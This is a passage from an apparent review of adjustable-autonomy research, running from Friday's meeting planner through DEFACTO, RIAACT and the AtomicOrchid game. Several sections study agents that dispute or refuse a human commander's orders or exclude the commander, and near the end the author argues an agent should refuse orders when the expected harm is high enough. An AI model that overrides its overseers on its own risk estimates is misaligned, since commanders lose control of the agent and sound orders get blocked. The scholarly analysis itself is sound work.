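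The developers mostly used a wait cost that grows exponentially in their own calculations, partly because it keeps the algebra simple. With a cost of the form $\omega e^{\omega t}$, the rule gives $T = \ln[\rho(Q_H - Q_A)/\omega^2]/\omega$ whenever that is positive. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in the difference in quality adds only a fixed number of minutes to the time-out, so the agent will not wait long even for a much better answer.

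### Buying time

At minute six of the example, the agent could set the clock back for a penalty of 1. It would gain from doing so at any penalty below 2.51, the difference between a fresh start, worth 6.51, and its own decision, worth 4. Under the second lemma, which generalises this comparison, a coordination change belongs in a strategy if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than its penalty.

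Postponing is most useful when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to reply. It does little good at either extreme, because a user who is very likely to reply soon would have answered anyway, and one who is very unlikely to reply will probably not use the extra time. In the right-hand column of the table, adding the postponement lowers the value of the strategy from 1.20 to −2.23.

The agent should postpone before minute six. Minute six is the right time to give up waiting if the alternative is a decision worth 4, but postponing is a better alternative. If postponing sets the clock back to zero, the best time to do it is about minute 4.5, which makes the strategy worth 7.04.

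A second postponement would raise that to about 7.26 and a third to about 7.37. If each one carries the same penalty, the gains shrink but never disappear, so the best strategy in the example is to postpone after every three and a half minutes of silence until the user replies, which is worth about 7.47. Friday behaved much like this when it put off one meeting almost 50 times. Such behaviour is the best available if the twentieth postponement annoys people no more than the first, even though it looked like a stupid rule.

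Repeated delays do annoy attendees more, and the agent's penalty for delaying a meeting should reflect that. According to the third lemma, any number of coordination changes can be the best one, depending on the penalty for waiting, reply times and decision quality. Scerri and colleagues let the penalty for a delay rise each time the same meeting was delayed. In the version that ran in the office, they made the penalty for the fourth delay infinite.

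Together, the three lemmas mean that a longer strategy is sometimes worse than a single choice. An agent that always follows the most elaborate plan makes the same kind of mistake as one that always waits five minutes.

### The planner inside Friday

The formulas don't account for a user who leaves his office, which raises his reply time from five minutes to an hour. The planner handles this with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step.

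Each state in the general form of Friday's MDP records who has control of the decision, whether that person has replied, and the time. The agent can transfer control to anyone on its list, make a coordination change, or wait. If it waits for a minute while the user has control, the probability of moving to a state in which he has replied is his response probability for that minute. A coordination change moves the state to an earlier time. The reward falls by the increase in *W* for each minute without a decision, and by the set penalty for each coordination change. When the person in control replies, the reward rises by the quality of the decision.

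Waiting without asking can also be sensible. Long before a meeting, neither Friday nor its user can reliably predict whether he will be on time, so a question would interrupt him for a poor answer.

A standard method called value iteration finds the best action for every state. It gives each state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces that value with what the best action would earn immediately plus the average value of the states it leads to, until the values settle. The result is a *policy*, a table of what to do in each state. Friday looked up its current state, carried out the action listed there, and looked again when the state changed, for example because the user had replied, left the building or arrived in the meeting room.

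The MDP for a meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the developers divided time very finely. Each state recorded the meeting's original time, its current time, whether it had begun, and the user's location, which helped predict when he would arrive. Rewards depended on how many people were waiting, how important the meeting was, and how important the user was to it. Asking the user reduced the reward, and a message to a mobile phone reduced it more than a dialog box on the screen.

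### Rules that users could set

The quality of the planner's choices depends on the quality of its numbers, and users may know things about themselves that the developers do not. Few people could express this knowledge as a table of probabilities, so Scerri and colleagues let users write constraints that forbid or require a particular action or state. Some users forbade Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime. Others forbade it from acting alone when they were in their offices at the start of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer.

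If a constraint forbids a state, Friday must also avoid any earlier action that might lead there, even with a small probability. The planner works backwards from the forbidden states to find and remove these actions, then looks for the best policy using the actions that remain. Prohibitions take precedence over requirements, and requirements over expected utility. The software can detect when these conflict and notify the user.

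To measure the effect, the developers collected ten different constraints from all the users and applied them to one version of the meeting MDP. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of its 2,760 states and cut the average number of permitted actions in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. They also halved the number of digits in the count of possible strategies. Planning took 28 per cent less time, and 53 per cent less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states. No single user was able or willing to write ten constraints, and even all ten together left Friday many choices, so the constraints could supplement the planner but not replace it.

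Constraints of this kind are useful in an emergency assistant because a user can rely on a prohibition to hold even when the numbers used to calculate expected utility change. They are dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the woman with the phone, thinking of the evenings when she drops it on the sofa, specifies that it may never call an ambulance without her permission. If she falls and loses consciousness, the phone will keep asking her, however much harm it estimates. She could add a requirement that it call after a minute's silence, but the two rules conflict, and the prohibition would win under Friday's order of precedence.

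### Tests of the model

Most of the tests in the 2002 article compare the model with the planner, or the planner with itself under different settings. They show whether the mathematics gives sensible results, but give little evidence about whether users were better off.

The developers calculated the expected utility of four simple strategies for two kinds of meeting and three possible user locations, then compared these strategies with the one the planner chose.

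| User's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small meeting, user takes an active part* | | | | | |
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| *Large meeting, user only listens* | | | | | |
| Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
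| Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| At the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Waiting forever does extremely badly in every row, with absurd figures because the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Asking for a while and then acting is usually much better than acting at once. The exception is a large meeting when the user is away from the department, because a timely answer is then too unlikely for asking to help. Postponing helps very little, if at all.

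Scerri and colleagues report that the model matches the planner almost exactly, but only if one ignores the postponements at the start of a strategy. Four of the six rows have two of these. The planner can postpone the meeting before it asks the user, because the user's movements may make the situation clearer in the meantime. The simpler model does not include those movements. This explanation is fair, but the model still failed to predict the two postponements, which the other people at the meeting would notice first.

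The developers also tested whether longer strategies are useful outside this office. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with random reply times and decision quality. Each group included an agent that could answer immediately but made worse decisions than everyone else. In about 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. These longer strategies appeared mainly when delay did moderate harm. When delay did little harm, the agent usually handed the decision to the best person and did not take it back. When delay did great harm, it gave that person a short time to answer and then took over. The 70 per cent figure depends on how the developers drew their random numbers, so it is not an estimate for real teams, but the link between the harm from delay and the best strategy follows from the model and should hold more widely.

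The developers also changed the rewards in Friday's MDP and counted the states in which the policy was to ask. As they raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting from zero, Friday at first asked in more states and then in fewer. When the penalty is small, a mistake hardly matters, so Friday can act alone. When it is very large, Friday can safely decide by itself not to reschedule. Only in between is the choice difficult enough to justify a question. The number of states also rose and then fell as the developers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but at the upper end Friday acted alone despite being uncertain, because the penalty for waiting for a reply was too large.

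The worked example has no such peak. The quality of the agent's decision is fixed at 4, so a higher wait cost always shortens the time-out. In Friday's MDP, the wait cost also determines how much harm Friday's own mistakes do, so raising it makes both waiting and acting alone worse. Higher stakes can therefore make an emergency agent ask less. Even if the agent has consulted the commander more often as incidents became more serious, its designer cannot assume that it will do so in the worst ones.

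The developers also tested how much small errors in the settings changed the policy. Slight changes to the values they used in the office made little difference. At other values the policy changed abruptly, especially when they varied how much a meeting was worth without the user. They took this as a warning for other applications. The warning is serious for emergencies, where nobody has seven months of daily practice to find a stable setting.

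The most practical result came from the auctions for research talks. According to the model, one fixed strategy is enough when circumstances hardly vary. Delay was about equally harmful in every auction, and the group's bids arrived fairly regularly. The developers replaced the whole planner with three lines of code that followed HA, and ran them on the logs of three earlier auctions. The planner had closed these with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the available time left. The three lines would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent left, a difference of a few hours at most. Three auctions are a small sample, but the result fits the theory, and it shows that the full planner was necessary for meetings because their circumstances kept changing.

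Scerri and colleagues compared their model with other researchers' data only once, using a 2001 experiment by Goodrich and colleagues in which people controlled robots remotely and sometimes neglected them. Performance fell steeply with neglect when a robot was under full remote control, but much less when it could find its own way. Scerri and colleagues assigned a strategy to each of the experiment's four control systems and obtained curves of the same general shape. Because they assigned the strategies after the results were known and matched only the shape, the comparison shows that the model can describe such data but not that it could have predicted them.

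### When the agent cannot observe its user

Friday's MDP treats the current state, including the user's location, as known, and only future states as uncertain. The agent could therefore count a user who was reading at his desk as absent.

A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, removes this assumption. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, called its belief, and updates it with every observation. Suppose, with invented figures, that Friday starts with a belief of 80 per cent that the user is in his office. His keyboard is then idle for ten minutes, which happens 30 per cent of the time when he is there and always when he is not. The probability that he is there falls to about 55 per cent. Friday now has a reason to ask him before it moves the meeting, and part of the value of asking is the information it would give about where he is.

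Tambe's group took up this approach a few years later. Varakantham (2007), in *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, criticised the earlier work with MDPs for ignoring uncertainty in observations. His main example is an agent that helps a group finish a set of tasks before a deadline. The agent has to estimate each person's progress and can overestimate it. At each step it can wait, ask the person about their progress, or give the task to somebody else. A small version has five levels of progress and five decision points, and the agent may see the true level or one level above it. An agent that treated every observation as correct could leave a task with somebody who had barely started.

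Such a policy takes a long time to compute because it must cover every possible belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only a few states. *Exploiting Belief Bounds* (Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2005) reduced the work by ignoring beliefs that cannot arise. For example, a user who is in his office now will not be five miles away in five seconds, so the agent does not need a plan for that. This change made two of the fastest exact methods of the time about ten times faster or more.

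Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, also accepted slightly worse policies in exchange for speed, with a guaranteed limit on the loss. They argued that such guarantees become critical where human safety is at stake, as in disaster rescue. Their method discards a candidate plan unless it beats the others by more than a small margin for at least one belief. The total loss cannot exceed twice that margin multiplied by the number of possible observations and the number of steps. With a margin of 0.01, five observations and five steps, the policy is at most 0.5 worse than the best. This guarantee assumes that the probabilities in the model are right, and the policy can be much worse if they are wrong. The group tested the method on standard problems, such as finding a way through corridors, and on one derived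 from the board game Scotland Yard, but not with people who used an agent in their daily lives.

More recent work treats the user's state of mind as a hidden variable. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot working under human supervision has to decide when to ask for assistance, but it cannot observe whether the human's trust in it is high or low. The paper uses an experiment with 39 college students, each of whom took part for about an hour, to estimate how trust and behaviour change. Those students were in a very different situation from an incident commander at the end of a night shift, but the parameters at least came from observed behaviour.

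### Silence, several questions and wrong answers

Some of the model's assumptions are harmless in an office but risky in an emergency. One is that a user who has been silent for ten minutes is as likely to reply in the next minute as he was at the start. The developers found this a reasonable approximation for people moving around a building, but it is wrong for somebody who may be unconscious. Suppose there is an even chance that the user in the worked example cannot reply at all, and that he otherwise takes five minutes on average to reply. Each minute of silence then makes an answer less likely. The stopping rule still works if the reply rate falls as the silence continues, and the best time-out drops from six minutes to about 2.3. The agent may also be able to infer from the silence what has happened to the user and so decide better, which would shorten the wait further. The general model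 can represent both effects because it lets reply rates and decision quality vary with time, but a designer has to put them in.

Coordination changes are also harder to find in an emergency. An agent can delay most meetings while it waits for an answer, but it cannot postpone an injury. In a fire, it might hold a crew at a junction from which the crew can reach either of two buildings while the commander decides between them. Like moving a meeting, this gives the commander more time, but the crew arrives later. Where no such step exists, the agent can only ask, act and set a time-out on its question.

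Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each decision in isolation. In practice, an agent that asks several questions at once makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. If competing questions double the mean reply time in the worked example to ten minutes, the best time-out falls to three minutes and the strategy's value drops from 6.51 to 4.82. At a large incident, a dozen agents could each have a good reason to ask the commander something, but together they could make it pointless for any of them to ask. The agents in the model do not take one another's questions into account. They also cannot act provisionally and let the user reverse the decision, an option the developers left for future work.

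The most important assumption is that a user who answers is right. The general model does not require it, since decision quality accounts for the harm done by mistakes and a designer can give the user a low value for it. But Friday's planner treated every reply as correct. If a user said he needed another 15 minutes, it planned for him to arrive in 15 minutes. The later POMDP work kept a version of this assumption. In Varakantham's task example, the agent's own observations are unreliable, but it treats a person's report of his progress as exact.

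In the worked example, suppose the user's decision is worth 10 when it is right and −20 when it is wrong. If he is wrong one time in ten, his decisions are worth 7 on average, and the best time-out falls from six minutes to three. An agent that treats him as infallible waits six minutes and gets 4.41 instead of 4.74. If he is wrong one time in five, his decisions are worth 4 on average, the same as the agent's, so there is no reason to ask him. An agent that treats him as infallible still waits six minutes and gets 2.31, when it could have had 4 by acting at once.

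An error rate of one in five would be surprising in an office, because the questions concern the user's own plans, though he may misjudge the traffic. An incident commander has to answer questions about crews he cannot see and fires that have grown since the last report. The planner doesn't let the agent object to an answer, or explain what it knows and ask again. When Tambe's group moved from meetings to simulated fires, the human's decisions sometimes left the team worse off.

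## Simulated fire response, 2004 to 2009

Friday worked for one user, who was usually right about his own plans. Tambe's group next gave one commander a team of agents to fight fires in a simulated city, where the commander could easily be wrong. The results are therefore evidence only about software and volunteers at a screen.

### A commander and a team of engines

The group named its system DEFACTO, short for "Demonstrating Effective Flexible Agent Coordination of Teams through Omnipresence". *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) starts from a scenario that worried firefighters in Los Angeles, in which somebody shoots down an airliner with a shoulder-launched missile as it comes in to land, and the wreck starts fires in several places at once. DEFACTO used RoboCup Rescue, an existing simulator of city disasters, and the group built scenarios for a dense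 block of Kobe in Japan and for its own, more open university campus. Uncontained fires spread to neighboring buildings, and the aim was to save as many buildings as possible.

Each fire engine had a *proxy*, an agent that coordinated with the proxies of the other engines. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) explains how the proxies shared out work by passing tokens, so that no central program had to track every engine. Each token stands for one task, such as fighting the fire in a particular building. The first proxy to receive a token calculates the minimum capability an engine needs for the task and attaches this threshold to the token. A proxy whose engine falls below the threshold passes the token on. If the engine qualifies but the task would overload it, the proxy keeps the tasks that make the best use of the engine and passes on the rest.

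The human user played the incident commander. A flat map showed the whole area, with a list of the fires that the proxies had referred to the commander, who could then assign engines to them. A three-dimensional view let the commander drop to street level and look around from the position of one crew. In a test, 20 people who knew the campus took 17.1 seconds on average to find a building in this view, compared with 29.3 seconds on the map. They also assigned engines to two burning buildings using only the map, then saw the same scene in three dimensions, and 90 per cent changed their assignment. The new assignments were not necessarily better, and some people might have changed their minds after a second look at the map. The developers left the three-dimensional view out of their main experiment, so they did not find out whether it saved any buildings.

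DEFACTO's practical use was in training. The Los Angeles Fire Department had been training commanders by projecting a picture of a disaster onto a screen. The commander sat at a desk with an assistant who took notes, while firefighters taken off duty played the crews by radio from the back of the room. DEFACTO replaced those firefighters with agents, so the department could run larger exercises with fewer people. Schurr, Patil, Pighin and Tambe later used the department's comments and some early exercises to improve the displays and adjust the difficulty and scale of the scenarios. By June 2007 the Los Angeles County Fire Department was training recruits with the system, according to Campus Technology's *USC Computer Science Grad Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007).

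The group also demonstrated DEFACTO repeatedly to police and fire staff, and reported very positive feedback. That feedback is weak evidence that the tool teaches anything, and even weaker evidence that it would work at a fire. DEFACTO was a prototype training tool and did not direct engines at real fires.

### Who decides for a team

The strategies of Scerri and colleagues dealt with one decision at a time. In DEFACTO, several engines fight many fires at once and share one commander, so the developers defined strategies for the team as a whole:

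| Strategy | Symbol | Who assigns an engine to a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Team only | A<sub>T</sub> | The proxies assign every engine |
| Human only | H | The commander assigns every engine |
| Team first | A<sub>T</sub>H | The fire goes to the commander only if no proxy in the team can take it |
| Engine first | AH | A proxy that cannot take the fire immediately refers it to the commander, without trying the rest of the team |

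The developers assumed that the commander makes better decisions than the agents, starts later than they do, and cannot direct every engine. The number of engines he uses effectively rises with the size of the team but levels off below a personal limit.

In their model, the team earns the decision quality once for every engine at each time step, and loses one point for every fire that no engine has dealt with. Let there be *n* engines, *F* fires and *T* steps. Let $n_H$ be the number of engines that the commander uses effectively and $t_H$ the step at which he starts. The first two strategies are then worth

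$$EU(\text{team}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\,n\,Q_A - (F - n\,t)\,\right]$$

$$EU(\text{human}) = \sum_{t=t_H}^{T} \left[\,n_H\,Q_H - (F - n_H\,(t - t_H))\,\right] - F\,(t_H - 1)$$

The last term is the penalty for the fires that burn while everybody waits for the commander.

In an invented example with 60 fires and five steps, the agents' decisions are worth 4 and the commander's 15, and the commander starts at step two. The 60 fires subtract 300 points under either strategy, so they don't affect the comparison. Each engine contributes 35 points when the agents direct it and 66 when the commander uses it effectively.

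| Engines | Engines the commander uses effectively | Team only | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 140 | 158 |
| 6 | 3 | 210 | 198 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 350 | 248 |

The commander does better than the agents with four engines but worse with six or ten. A more skilful commander would do better than the agents with larger teams too, but as long as he has some limit, the agents will do better once the team is large enough. In a journal article on DEFACTO, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) proposed using such calculations to predict which strategy would work best.

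In this model, adding an engine to the team never worsens the human-only result, though it may improve it only a little.

### Three volunteers

The developers tested the three strategies that involve a human on three volunteers, who each played the commander with four, six and ten engines. Each volunteer did three runs of every combination of strategy and number of engines, always with the same fires at the start. A run took 15 minutes, so each volunteer spent about nine hours in total, including two hours learning the system. The developers compared the results with those of the agents acting alone, which saved 50 buildings with four engines.

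The strategies that involved a human did better than the agents alone with four engines, but with ten, the agents alone beat every other strategy for subjects 1 and 3. This surprised the developers, because several of them had concluded in earlier work that human involvement always helped.

Going from four engines to six also lowered the number of buildings saved for subjects 2 and 3, under both the team-first and engine-first strategies. The number recovered with ten engines. The agents alone, by contrast, saved more buildings each time they received more engines. No strategy was best throughout. With four engines, the team-first strategy beat the human-only strategy for all three subjects. In some cases, the simpler engine-first strategy beat team-first.

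The model had ruled out the drop at six engines, so the developers looked for the assumption that had failed. They estimated how many engines each volunteer used effectively, by dividing the volunteer's orders by the number the agents gave per engine when they worked alone. The estimate was about the same for four engines and six. They also counted the orders themselves:

| Orders given with 4, 6 and 10 engines | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 |
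|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 91, 92, 154 | 138, 129, 180 | 117, 132, 152 |
| Engine first | 118, 128, 132 | 146, 144, 72 | 133, 136, 97 |
| Team first | 104, 83, 64 | 109, 120, 38 | 116, 58, 57 |

Schurr and colleagues conclude that the volunteers gave about as many orders with six engines as with four, and look to the quality of those orders to explain the worse result with six. Several engines put out a fire faster and more reliably than one, but with six engines the volunteers sent fewer to each fire. They apparently spread the larger team over more fires and put fewer of them out.

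This account is plausible, but the table does not support all of it. Under the team-first strategy, Subject 3 gave only half as many orders with six engines as with four, so that volunteer may also have intervened too little. The paper does not explain the recovery with ten engines. Subject 2 gave 120 team-first orders with six engines and 38 with ten, so the result may have improved because the agents were handling most of the fires without help.

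Three people are enough to cast doubt on a general claim that human help always improves the result, but too few to establish how often it does harm, or at what team size. Each average rests on three runs, and Schurr and colleagues report no statistical test. Under the two mixed strategies, the result fell in four of the six comparisons between four engines and six. Six coin tosses give four or more heads about a third of the time. This count ignores the size of the drops, which the developers describe as noticeable, but with so few runs even a large drop could be partly luck.

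The developers also describe their subjects only as volunteers, and an experienced fire officer might know better than to send single engines to many fires. But the volunteers had only this task to attend to, while an officer at a real fire must also deal with a radio, anxious crews and a street full of people.

Schurr and colleagues suggest choosing a strategy for a particular commander by measuring how good his decisions are in a trial with about four engines, and comparing the result with what the agents achieve alone. If their explanation of the drop is right, such a trial would have overrated their own volunteers, whose decisions were good with four engines but worse with six. An agent would therefore have to keep measuring the commander's decisions during the incident, when it has little time to see how they turn out.

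Schurr and colleagues used the results to show that a response system needs flexible strategies, which in extreme circumstances may exclude the human altogether. The paper on training uses the same results as evidence that DEFACTO gives commanders a challenging exercise. The training argument needs less evidence, because an exercise in which people sometimes make things worse is useful even if nobody knows how often that happens outside it. To exclude a commander from decisions in a real fire, a department would need evidence from far more than three volunteers. It would also have to deal with the decisions that, according to the developers, humans must be allowed to make for moral or political reasons.

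### Obeying an order and preventing harm

Instead of leaving out a commander who makes bad decisions, an agent could keep taking orders and question the harmful ones. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2006) based this approach on the laws of robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The researchers hoped to turn the two laws into guarantees about how agents in a team would behave. A planner that maximises expected utility gives no such guarantee, because it will choose a plan with a small chance of a terrible outcome if the average outcome is good enough.

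They found three obstacles. First, Asimov had written for one robot and one human, and a fire involves many of each. Second, software cannot check for "harm" until somebody defines it in terms that the software can measure. Third, neither the agents nor the humans have perfect information, so an agent may not know whether obeying an order would do harm. The researchers concentrated on this last problem and proposed that an agent has to detect and overcome such uncertainty while still keeping to the laws. They took a different approach to the laws in each of two applications, which suggests that a designer cannot simply reuse one system's version in another.

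*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), a later paper by the same group, defines harm for fire teams. Its agents object when they believe that a human decision will substantially lower the team's average result, and they count as agreeing when they have too little information to judge. The "substantially" threshold matters because if every order that looked slightly worse than the agent's own plan counted as harm, the first law would always override the second, and the agent would obey only the orders it already agreed with.

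Uncertainty makes even a careful definition unreliable. In an invented example, a commander gives 100 orders, 10 of which are mistaken. An agent objects to 8 of the mistaken orders and to 9 of the 90 sound ones. It has judged 89 orders correctly, but 9 of its 17 objections are wrong. If it refused every order it objected to, it would block more sound orders than mistaken ones.

False alarms add up when several agents check the same order. If six agents check every order independently and each objects to one sound order in ten, 47 per cent of sound orders will draw at least one objection.

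### Disagreement as a step in the plan

Earlier planners, including Friday's, treated a human decision as final. In RIAACT ("Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time"), Schurr, Marecki and Tambe added an action called *resolve*, in which the agents and the human spend time settling a disagreement before anyone acts.

A decision in RIAACT is always in one of seven states. Either the agents or the human have control of it, or one side has decided and the other agrees or objects, which makes four more states, or the task is finished. The possible actions depend on the state:

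| State of the decision | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| The agents have control | Decide, or transfer control to the human |
| The human has control | Decide, or transfer control to the agents |
| One side has decided and the other agrees | Execute the decision |
| One side has decided and the other objects | Execute the decision anyway, or resolve the disagreement |
| Finished | None |

The other change concerns time. Friday's planner divided time into steps. With coarse steps, a planner can miss the last moment at which a dispute is still worth starting. With fine ones, the number of states becomes too large to handle during a fire. RIAACT keeps its seven states and calculates, for each of them, a value that varies continuously with the time left. The method is a *time-dependent* Markov decision process, in which the length of each action is itself uncertain. If *t* is the time left before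 the deadline, the value of being in state *s* is

$$V(s,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a) \int_0^{t} d(u)\,\left[\,R(s,a,s',t-u) + V(s',t-u)\,\right] du$$

Here *d*(*u*) is the probability density that action *a* takes time *u* when it leads to state *s'*, and *R* is the reward. Any action that takes longer than *t* earns nothing, because the deadline has passed. The agent looks up the action with the highest value for its current state and the time left, and takes it.

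In the group's first test, a human decision took three seconds on average, and a transfer or a step by the agents took half a second. Resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five, which would be quick for a conversation with a busy officer over the radio. The best action changed at these points:

| Situation | With more time left | Switching point | With less time left |
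|---|---|---|---|
| The agents have control | Transfer to the human | 3.9 seconds | The agents decide |
| The human has control | The human decides | 3.6 seconds | Transfer to the agents |
| The agents have decided and the human objects | Resolve | 14.8 seconds | Execute |

The first two points are close together because both depend largely on whether the human still has time to decide. The agents probably stop handing over slightly earlier because the transfer itself takes time.

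A short calculation gives a result close to the third point. The reward is the number of buildings saved, out of ten at risk. An agent decision is worth 6 if the human agrees with it, 5 if he does not, and nothing if it comes too late. Resolving a disagreement is therefore better than executing the decision despite it only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6. If resolution takes a mean of nine seconds with a standard deviation of five, the agents need 13.8 seconds to have that chance. They need about another half-second to carry out the result, for a total of 14.3 seconds. The agents give up early because resolving the disagreement would save only one more building, while running out of time would lose five.

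The 14.8-second figure applies when the human disputes a decision by the agents. When the agents dispute an order from the commander, the printed rewards make no sense. A human decision is worth 6 if the agents agree with it and 7.5 if they object. With these values, resolving a disagreement would take time and lower the decision's value from 7.5 to 6, so the agents should never do it. But the paper states that resolving a disagreement leads to a higher reward, and the agents are supposed to object to orders that lower the team's result.

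The two numbers are probably swapped. If agreed orders are worth 7.5 and disputed ones 6, the model behaves as the paper describes. The average human decision is still worth 6.75, because agreement and objection are equally likely in the test, and this is still higher than the agents' average of 5.5. With these values, the agents should dispute an order when they have at least an 80 per cent chance of settling the matter in time, which in the test above means until about 13.7 seconds before the deadline.

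### A simulated commander with 8.7 seconds

The group then tried RIAACT in DEFACTO with six engines. In every run, the commander had already given an order that the agents disputed, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread to neighbouring buildings and got out of control. Software played the commander so that the researchers could repeat the runs often enough for a statistical test. They assumed that half of the agents' objections were useful.

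They compared RIAACT with agents that always accepted the order and with agents that always rejected it, averaged the results over 50 runs, and repeated this for five assumptions about how long a dispute takes. Schurr and colleagues report that RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule. Its advantage shrank as disputes took longer, which is what one would expect with a deadline so close. For a normal distribution, the chance of settling a dispute within 8.7 seconds is as follows:

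| Mean length of a dispute (seconds) | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 5 | 48% |
| 12 | 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 2 | 5% |

If the rewards are 7.5 and 6, only the chance in the first row passes the 80 per cent mark. In the other four rows, the best policy is to carry out the order at once, so RIAACT should do exactly as well as an agent that always accepts. Yet the paper reports a statistically significant difference even in the last row (*p* = 0.0163). Perhaps mistaken orders did more harm in the simulator than the rewards imply. Or perhaps the agents could abandon an unfinished dispute and still carry out the order in time, in which case arguing would have done little harm. The paper does not settle this, so the size of RIAACT's advantage is hard to interpret.

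Disputes with the simulated commander were also much easier than they would be with a person. In the model, a dispute is a delay of random length that ends in agreement. The researchers left open how the two sides would reach agreement so that the framework would work with any method. A real commander might refuse to discuss the order, misunderstand the objection, or agree and then lose track of another fire because of the interruption. These runs could not test how people react when their software contradicts them, which is the most uncertain part of the idea.

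RIAACT reduces the risk that several agents will compete for the commander's attention, a problem Scerri and colleagues had left open. An agent that detects a disagreement commits the whole team to resolving it, so the others do not start the same argument separately, and the commander hears one objection to an order instead of six. False alarms remain, because any of the six agents can still be wrong.

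### Whether to delay an order

In RIAACT, an agent that disputes an order also delays carrying it out, because it must choose between resolving the disagreement and executing the order. Whether the delay is wise depends heavily on what happens if time runs out before the disagreement is resolved.

Suppose obeying an order is worth 10 if the order is sound and 4 if it is mistaken, and the agent's objections are right half the time. Obeying is then worth 7 on average. Suppose also that a dispute takes nine seconds on average, as in the third row of the table, and always leads to a decision worth 10 if it ends in time. With 8.7 seconds left and no fallback, 52 per cent of disputes run past the deadline with nothing done, so disputing is worth only 4.8 on average and the agent should obey.

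If the agent can carry out the original order at the last moment when the dispute is still going, disputing becomes worth 8.4, and the agent should object. This is H(T)A with the commander's order in place of the agent's own decision. An objection, like a question to the user, needs a time-out and an action to take when it expires.

This assumes that an order carried out 8.7 seconds late is as good as one carried out immediately, but fires grow in the meantime. In the example, the agent spends about 6.9 seconds on the dispute on average, so the advantage disappears if the delay loses more than about 0.21 points per second.

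Often the agent does not have to delay the order. If the commander sends an engine to the eastern fire and the proxy has information that the road is blocked, the engine can set off while the proxy reports the problem. If the commander then changes the order, the crew has wasted a short drive. RIAACT has no state for this, because executing a decision finishes the task. Delaying an order makes most sense when the crew cannot undo it, such as an order to enter a building that may collapse.

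The reason for the objection also matters. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* imagines a household robot that is supposed to dress a salad in the dining room. Its distracted owner tells it to pour the olive oil, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen, and the oil catches fire on the hot stove. One sentence from the robot saying where it was would have prevented the fire. Such an objection gives a person a fact they lacked, and they can judge it within seconds.

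An objection based only on a low score for the commander's plan is much harder to settle. The commander cannot check the calculation during a fire, and he may have a reason that no proxy can detect. An order that pulls an engine away from a burning house gets a low score from that engine's proxy, but the commander may need the engine to protect a hospital. In a case like this, I think the agent should obey and send the commander its estimate, which he can use or ignore.

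The case for refusing an order outright is strongest when obeying could kill somebody. Suppose obeying a sound order is worth 10, obeying a mistaken one is worth −50, and refusing is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the order is mistaken, obeying is worth 10 − 60*q* on average, so the agent should refuse when *q* is above one in six. The objections of the agent in the earlier example were right 47 per cent of the time, which is well above that threshold, so it should refuse when it objects, even though it would block more sound orders than mistaken ones.

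The calculation depends on how often the agent's objections are right, and the RIAACT experiment used an assumed rate of one half. Measuring the rate would require comparing agents' objections with the decisions of experienced commanders and with what happened afterwards. Without that measurement, a designer who lets an agent refuse orders also has to give the commander a quick way to overrule it, since a single faulty gas sensor could otherwise keep every crew out of a building with people inside.

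## Trials with human responders and the case against levels of autonomy, 2009 to 2016

In the RIAACT tests, software played the commander. ORCHID, a British research project, instead tested a planning agent on people who ran around a university campus and were free to refuse its instructions. The Orchid Project's *Disaster response* page gives the aim as continually varying the software's autonomy as an emergency develops. The field trials were games in which volunteers, mostly students, responded to a disaster simulated on their phones.

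### The AtomicOrchid game

In AtomicOrchid, a satellite with radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb, and a radioactive cloud is spreading from the debris. *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes how teams of eight had 30 minutes to carry virtual casualties, animals, fuel and supplies to safety across an area 400 metres square. Each team had two medics, two firefighters, two soldiers and two transporters. Every target needed a particular pair of roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for a casualty.

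At the highest radiation level, players lost two points of health a second, so even a player with the maximum of 100 would last only 50 seconds. Players could see the radiation level at their own position but not the shape of the cloud. A commander at headquarters could see the whole cloud and send them text messages.

The planning agent used a Markov decision process for the whole team. With eight players and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares, such a process has more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states, so nobody could compute a policy for all of them, as the developers of Friday had done for a single meeting. The agent planned only from the current situation, and in two stages. It first estimated the value of sending each possible pair to each target, by simulating the rescue and what the team could do afterwards. If $v_{jk}$ is the value of sending pair *k* to target *j*, the agent then chose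 the assignments that solve

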